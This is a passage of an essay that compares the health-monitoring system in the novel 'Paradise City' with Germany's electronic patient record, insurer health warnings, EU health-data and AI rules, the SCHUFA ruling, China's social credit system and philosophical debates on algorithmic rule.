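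The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because Liina has her own prejudices. Before she has spoken to the doctor, she is certain that "not a word" of the jackal story is true. The other official reports that Gallus checks in these chapters, about the boars and the bear, are also false, so a distrustful reader would have guessed right each time without checking. The novel would have shown why checking matters if even one ministry report had turned out to be accurate.

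## The novel's system compared with real health data, social scoring and technocratic rule

Readers who already distrust health ministries may well recognise the real German health system in KOS. Since January 2025, statutory health insurers have created an electronic patient record for every member who does not object. Since 2024, a separate law has let them search their members' data for signs of illness and write to the members concerned. This practice is closer to KOS than the patient record is.

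### The electronic patient record

Practices and hospitals have had to add documents such as test results to Germany's electronic patient record since October 2025. Just over 73 million of the 74.5 million people with statutory insurance have one, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakten füllen sich* (2026). Every week, medical staff upload three million documents and open lists of prescribed medicines more than 35 million times. The record is meant to spare patients duplicate examinations and help doctors notice medicines that shouldn't be taken together. Unlike KOS, the novel's system, it doesn't take measurements or order treatment.

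Germany's electronic patient record is also easy to leave. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' umbrella association, tells patients that the record is voluntary, that objecting brings no penalty, and that an objection deletes the record and its contents. Patients who keep the record can still object to particular uses of their data, as the Bavarian data protection commissioner explains in *Widerspruchsrechte der Versicherten bei der elektronischen Patientenakte* (2025).

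Few people object to having a record. The ministry's figures imply that about 2 percent of those insured have none. In a telephone survey of 1,500 people for the federal data protection commissioner, 7 percent said they had objected, and projekt29 reports that over half of them gave data protection and security as their main reason. The gap may partly exist because the ministry's figure covers records that insurers have created and may include some that patients later deleted.

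It is harder to say whether everyone else has consented. Up to nine in ten respondents in the same survey wanted to keep their record, but only 12 percent had registered for the app that lets them manage it. Gematik, the national agency for digital medicine, puts the share at about 8 percent, according to *Elektronische Patientenakte* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, 2026). *Bekannt, aber kaum genutzt* (Hesse, 2026) describes a survey of 5,000 people for the pharmaceutical industry, which found that 23.5 percent use the record. That figure may be higher because "use" can mean several things. German patients know that the record exists and can refuse it, so they are much freer than Beck's characters. But most have never looked at theirs, and the opt-out system treats their inaction as agreement.

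Patients have reasons to want the electronic patient record. AOK-Bundesverband's *Große Zustimmung für verpflichtende Nutzung der elektronischen Patientenakte durch Ärztinnen und Ärzte* (2025) reported that in a survey for the insurer AOK, 83 percent supported the rule that obliges doctors to fill in the record and 14 percent opposed it. AOK has an interest in that result, but it is easy to see why someone with six prescriptions from four doctors would support the rule.

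The best-documented weakness is security. In 2023, when parliament was preparing the opt-out, the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) urged it to keep end-to-end encryption and not to weaken login security. In December 2024, Bianca Kastl and Martin Tschirsich showed at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, that an attacker with a medical practice's credentials could open other people's records without their insurance cards. Gematik added safeguards before the nationwide launch in April 2025. Within days, the hackers bypassed one of them with an electronic substitute for the card, and Gematik blocked that method.

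These flaws expose patients to thieves and blackmailers. The harm from KOS comes from the people who are supposed to run it, so better encryption would not help the Parallels.

Ulrich Kelber, the commissioner at the time of the 2023 warning, has since co-written a different criticism. *Arbeitsgruppe GeBeDi* (Adler, Kelber and Lüder, 2026) accepts that digital technology could improve treatment, prevention and research, but argues that the main components of the German system currently achieve none of this. That criticism hardly applies to KOS, whose care works very well for those who receive it.

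### Health warnings from the insurer

Section 25b of Social Code Book V, the law on statutory health insurance, allows insurers to run automated searches through data they already hold. They may look for rare diseases, cancer, dangers from medicines, missing vaccinations and comparably serious risks. They don't need members' consent, but members can object. If a search reveals a concrete danger, the insurer must tell the member and phrase the message as a non-binding recommendation to seek medical help.

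As in KOS, an institution collects data about someone's body, a program evaluates the data, and the institution contacts the person without being asked. Insurers have much poorer data, however. They search billing records, which show diagnoses and prescriptions, often months late, and they don't receive a stream of blood values or movements. The process also ends with a letter, which the recipient can throw away.

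Most people who receive a warning from their health insurer seem not to take up the care offered. By July 2026, insurers had sent warnings to about 1.5 million people, and some 110,000 of them, or 7 percent, then took up a specific offer of care, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Datengestützte Prävention* (2026). In November, *Jeder Zehnte folgt Gesundheitsempfehlung von Krankenkassen* (2026) put the share at about one in ten. The insurers' association drew a positive conclusion from the July figures, but those figures measure appointments, not illnesses prevented, and some of these people would have gone to the doctor anyway.

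About 17,600 people had objected to the searches, fewer than 4 in every 10,000. Roughly 80 times as many have no patient record, although the searches do more with people's data than the record does. Perhaps members find the letters harmless, but more likely few know about the searches, as the title of n-tv's consumer guide to the rule, *Gewusst?* ("Did you know?", 2026), suggests.

The argument for the searches is that an insurer has information no single doctor has. If a cardiologist and a dentist each prescribe a medicine without knowing about the other, both bills still go to the same insurer. But insurers also pay for the treatment. A warning about a missed vaccination may save them money and help the patient, but with an expensive therapy the two interests can conflict. The press statement *Bewertung von Gesundheitsrisiken gehört in die Hände von Ärztinnen und Ärzten* (2026) says that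 only doctors should assess individual risks and recommend treatment. The Freie Ärzteschaft, an association of independent doctors, warns against giving insurers the power to steer care. Doctors are also defending their own interests here, but they are right that insurers are not neutral when they advise on treatment they pay for.

A government bill on health data, known as GeDIG, could bring the real system closer to the novel. According to APOTHEKE ADHOC's *GeDIG* (2026), the cabinet approved it in July 2026, insurers called it an important step, and doctors warned of a dangerous change of principle. Klaus Reinhardt, president of the German Medical Association, supports the bill's aims but shares the worry (*GeDIG*, 2026). In October, experts gave the Bundestag their views on the bill. The government wants it to protect patients better from serious illness, but the family doctors' association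 fears that insurers could look at patients' most intimate data and speaks of a "dam breaking", according to n-tv's *Hausärzte sehen "Dammbruch" in geplantem Digitalgesetz* (2026). Insurers create the patient records but have not been allowed to read the medical documents in them. A program that could search those documents as well as the bills would have far more information about each member, though members would still be free to ignore its advice.

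Silja Samerski, a biologist and social scientist, doubts that this freedom is worth much. In *Kontrollierte Selbstbestimmung* ("Controlled self-determination"), Samerski (2022) argues that the health system informs patients in order to steer their behaviour, and counts them as self-determined only when they choose what experts consider right. She draws on the sociologist David Armstrong, who in the 1990s described a shift from clinical medicine, which treats the sick, to "surveillance medicine", which watches the healthy for risks and so makes everyone a possible patient. Samerski also objects that a probability describes a population, not any individual in it.

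That last objection goes too far. If 30 in 100 people with a certain blood pressure have a stroke, no one can tell in advance which 30, but each of the 100 still has a reason to consider treatment. Some warnings under section 25b, such as those about missing vaccinations, involve no forecast.

Beck was more perceptive about the direction of policy. She noted in 2022 that an official expert council had proposed giving everyone a patient record from birth unless they opted out, and three years later Germany introduced an opt-out system. Turning section 25b into KOS would require abolishing the right to object, adding sensors and replacing advice with orders. Parliament would have to pass each change in public, giving people a chance to stop it that nobody in the novel's Germany seems to have had.

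### Research and the European Health Data Space

Health data can also help people other than the patient. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, came into force in March 2025 and will apply in stages. It will let doctors in one member state see records from another and open health data to research, in most cases from March 2029. Researchers will need a permit and will work in a secure environment with data that are anonymous or carry a code instead of a name. The regulation forbids using the data to someone's detriment, such as by raising their insurance premium or refusing them a job. Patients can opt out of research use without giving reasons, but a member state may override the opt-out for certain public purposes. Elektroniknet's *Das GeDIG erklärt* reports that the German bill will lay the groundwork for the regulation and, according to the government, save 445 million euros.

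In *Gesundheit und Digitalisierung* (2024), an issue of the magazine *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, Stefan Heinemann and David Matusiewicz argue that there is a duty to use digital technology in medicine wherever it violates no higher value. A defender of KOS might cite this argument, but it excludes KOS if the freedom to refuse treatment is a higher value.

Two members of the German Ethics Council, Judith Simon and Mark Schweda, discuss what patients owe to research in the interview *Datenräume können Klarheit und Transparenz schaffen* ("Data spaces can create clarity and transparency"). Schweda finds it worth considering that people who benefit from medicine have some moral responsibility to contribute data. When in doubt, though, he thinks individuals' control over their data must take precedence, because Germany has experience of regimes that used individuals for research in the name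 of the collective. He also points out that an opt-out is a major change, because until now researchers needed a patient's informed consent to a particular project. He is surprised at how quietly Germany is giving up this principle.

Simon is ambivalent about sharing health data. Germany lacked data in many places during the pandemic, but the benefits of sharing them are uneven. A healthy person with a high income may get better terms by disclosing data, while someone worse off gets worse terms and has good reason to refuse. Yet medicine might treat such groups better if it had more data about them. The Parallels are an extreme case of the problem Simon describes. Karško says many of them are chronically ill, so KOS could learn a lot from them, but they have every reason not to trust it.

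The European system resembles KOS in its scale and in treating silence as agreement, but its researchers look for patterns and cannot order a patient to do anything. Their work leads back to an individual only if a study finds something important about a participant's health, which the authorities can then pass on unless the participant has asked not to know.

### Does KOS give people a score?

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or traits and treating them better or worse in unrelated areas of life as a result. The critics, interviews, publisher's texts and opening chapters of *Paradise City* describe monitoring, treatment orders and the exclusion of the Parallels, but no such score. Liina is waiting for permission to move into her own flat, but nothing links the decision to her conduct.

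Other German novels do use scores. In Marc-Uwe Kling's satire *QualityLand* (2017), a program sorts citizens into social categories that shape their work and relationships, whereas KOS deals mainly with people's bodies. Maiste's thesis *Der Einfluss technologischer Errungenschaften auf den gesellschaftlichen Stellenwert eines Individuums* (2025) examines *QualityLand* and also discusses Julia von Lucadou's *Die Hochhausspringerin* (2018), where people with higher scores get more luxurious homes. Maiste, following earlier research, observes that a scoring system relies on self-discipline, because people conform to earn privileges. KOS doesn't depend on people's ambition because it issues orders.

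The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring by companies and the state since February 2025, and a system can fall under the ban without displaying a number. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the result leads to unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones duties for high-risk AI systems but does not change this ban.

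The ban would probably not cover most of what KOS does. Ordering heart medicine because of a heart reading keeps the data in their original context, and other laws, on bodily integrity, govern when doctors may treat people against their will. Expelling someone from the city because of a chronic illness is different, since medical data would then be used to decide where a person may live. The ban would very likely apply if KOS picked out those people, but not if officials picked them out by hand from a paper list, even though the expulsion would be just as cruel.

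Samerski describes a real health score from the company Dacadoo, whose platform turns health and lifestyle data into a number between 0 and 1,000. The company compares this number to a share price. The score is a fitness aid when a customer uses it to decide whether to go running, but an employer who used it to decide whom to dismiss would be much closer to what the EU prohibits.

### The SCHUFA ruling

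Germany's best-known score for individuals comes from SCHUFA, a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied a figure, while the lender made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. The Court held that calculating the score counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not be required to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it. In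 February 2025, in an Austrian case, the Court added that a company must explain intelligibly how it used a person's data, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough. The Commission has since proposed rewording Article 22 to make automated decisions about contracts easier.

Under the ruling, the novel's state could not evade the rules by putting a doctor like Ortlepp at the end of every KOS decision and claiming that a human being had made it. If she nearly always followed the program, its assessment would count as the decision. For health data the exceptions are narrower still, and require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects the patient's rights. The Parallels could at least ask a court why they had to leave, although an autocracy is unlikely to provide a court willing to hear them.

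### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is a loose collection of government databases, rules for companies and local experiments. Many people in the West imagine that it gives each citizen a single score, which cameras raise or lower all day, but researchers such as Jeremy Daum of Yale and Vincent Brussee have found no national score of this kind. A few cities have tried points for residents, often with small rewards, and much of the work involves officials exchanging files.

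The harshest measure is a court blacklist of people who have failed to obey judgments, mostly by not paying debts. They cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets until they comply. The penalty is unrelated to the debt, but enforcing it requires no AI because ticket sellers only have to check buyers against a list. In 2020 the Chinese government told authorities to impose such penalties only where they have a legal basis, after local officials had extended the idea to jaywalking and other petty offences.

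Beck's state is thus more centralised and technically advanced than the real Chinese system, but it lacks that system's famous score. The two are more alike in how little the public knows about them. Genia Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed about 2,200 Chinese internet users and found that 80 percent approved of social credit. Approval in an autocracy is hard to interpret because respondents may be cautious. Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, therefore told some students in an experiment about the system's potential for repression, and their support fell. This gives Gallus some encouragement, although students reading one text in a survey are much easier to persuade than the novel's passengers, who believe that everyone lies.

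### Good decisions that nobody can follow

Technocracy is rule by experts, on the grounds that they know best. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher asks what happens when programs take the experts' place. He sets privacy aside, so his argument would apply even if KOS never leaked or misused health data.

Danaher builds on David Estlund's argument against rule by the wise. Even if some political decisions are better than others and some people are better at finding them, Estlund argues, being right does not give those people authority over others, because authority needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. Danaher applies this argument to algorithms. A program may reach better decisions than a parliament or an official, but if people can neither understand the process nor take part in it, those decisions could still lack legitimacy.

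He considers two solutions and is pessimistic about both. Society could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but it would lose their benefits, such as finding diseases early. Or it could adapt, for example by having people check the results, but reviewers who cannot follow the calculation can only approve or overrule them blindly. Ortlepp would be in this position if KOS told her that a patient who feels fine needs an operation.

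Defenders of algorithmic decisions reply that human beings are not so transparent either. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that judges and officials often cannot give the real causes of their decisions, and that demanding more of a machine would be a double standard. Alex John London (2019) makes a similar point about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors had evidence that aspirin worked and prescribed it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On his view, carefully testing a program's accuracy can matter more than explaining its inner steps.

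London's reply is strong for diagnosis, since a patient with an undetected tumour would sensibly prefer an accurate program to a doctor who gives clear reasons and is wrong. But patients could always refuse aspirin, just as they can ask for a second opinion after an unexplained recommendation. An unexplained order removes that freedom, so KOS needs a justification that section 25b does not.

In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2019) defend the use of machine learning by public authorities. They argue that an authority can usually give adequate reasons by disclosing the goal it set for a program, the data it used and the tests of how well the program works. Citizens could then debate whether a health system should maximise average health or help the sickest first, even if none of them could retrace the calculations. This meets much of Danaher's objection,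 though it gives people a say over the rules and not over their own case. Schweda wants to go further and involve citizens in deciding what researchers should study. Samerski's essay suggests a reason for caution, since participation is worth little if the organisers have already decided what the participants should want. In her example, an expert council recommended more patient participation under the heading of "optimising user behaviour".

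KOS fails even by the standards of those who might defend it, because nobody outside it seems to know its goal or can test its results. Danaher's argument is needed only against a reformed version, in which an elected parliament sets the goal, independent scientists publish the tests and the orders remain binding. Such a system would be far better than Beck's, but a patient could still have to undergo an operation that no one can explain.

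According to the publisher's blurb, someone close to Liina has the power to decide who lives and who dies. This complicates the comparison because, to that extent, a person as well as a program rules the novel's citizens, and making the software easier to understand would not remove that person from power.
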